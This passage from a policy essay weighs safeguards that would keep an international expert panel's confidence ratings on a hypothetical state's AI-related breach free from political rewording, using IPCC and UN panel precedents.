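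The most direct safeguard would be to let experts set the confidence term, so that states could accept or reject a finding but not reword its rating. The chair at the IPCC's 2023 session in Interlaken came close to this by reminding delegations that the terms were the authors' responsibility. On its own, this rule would move the bargaining to the rest of the sentence, so it would also have to cover the claim, including who is named and what they did. It would also need a way to correct mistakes, because governments sometimes notice real ones, as India and the US did with the Himalayan glaciers. States could submit objections in writing, and the experts could publish their replies and change the text themselves if an objection was sound.

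Excluding the accused from the decision would remove State A's veto, but its allies could still use theirs. Syria had no vote in the Security Council, but Russia still ended the joint investigation. States could also dispute who counts as the accused if a company from one country trains a model in a second with money from a third. Exclusion makes most sense together with majority voting, and State A should keep the right to reply because it may have the only evidence that would clear it.

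If the rules allowed named dissent, the text could keep "high confidence" and print State A's objection next to it. Readers would learn little from that objection alone, because State A would deny a breach whether or not there had been one. Dissent from a state with no obvious interest would be more informative, particularly if it came with reasons, like the NSA's lower confidence in one judgment about Russia. Silence from a close ally of State A might also be informative. The IPCC already allows recorded disagreement, but governments avoid it, so a dissent should probably be printed automatically whenever a state maintains its objection.

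If the experts' draft were public before states discussed it, anyone could see whether the confidence term had changed. The UN panel has a modest version of this practice, since it promises to list earlier versions of its brief next to the current one. States could still change the term, but they would have to explain why. They might also shift their pressure to the weeks before the first draft, when it leaves less of a record. Some of the evidence could not be published. METR's investigators dealt with that by stating at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, which is worth copying wherever evidence is secret.

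Automatic release would probably do the most to protect the experts' confidence term. If states had not agreed within, say, thirty days, the experts' text would come out with its original rating. State A could no longer block publication by refusing to agree, and the experts could reject a weaker term they thought was wrong without putting publication at risk. The UN's North Korea panel lacked such a rule, and first Russia and then the United States blocked its 2018 report. Automatic release would work only if it did not depend on a further decision by an official whom states can pressure.

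A state that cannot stop one finding may try to stop the next by cutting the experts' budget or ending their mandate. Longer mandates and advance funding would make that harder. Neither would get inspectors into State A's data centre, and without access the experts may have to state low confidence, even if their wording is well protected from political pressure.
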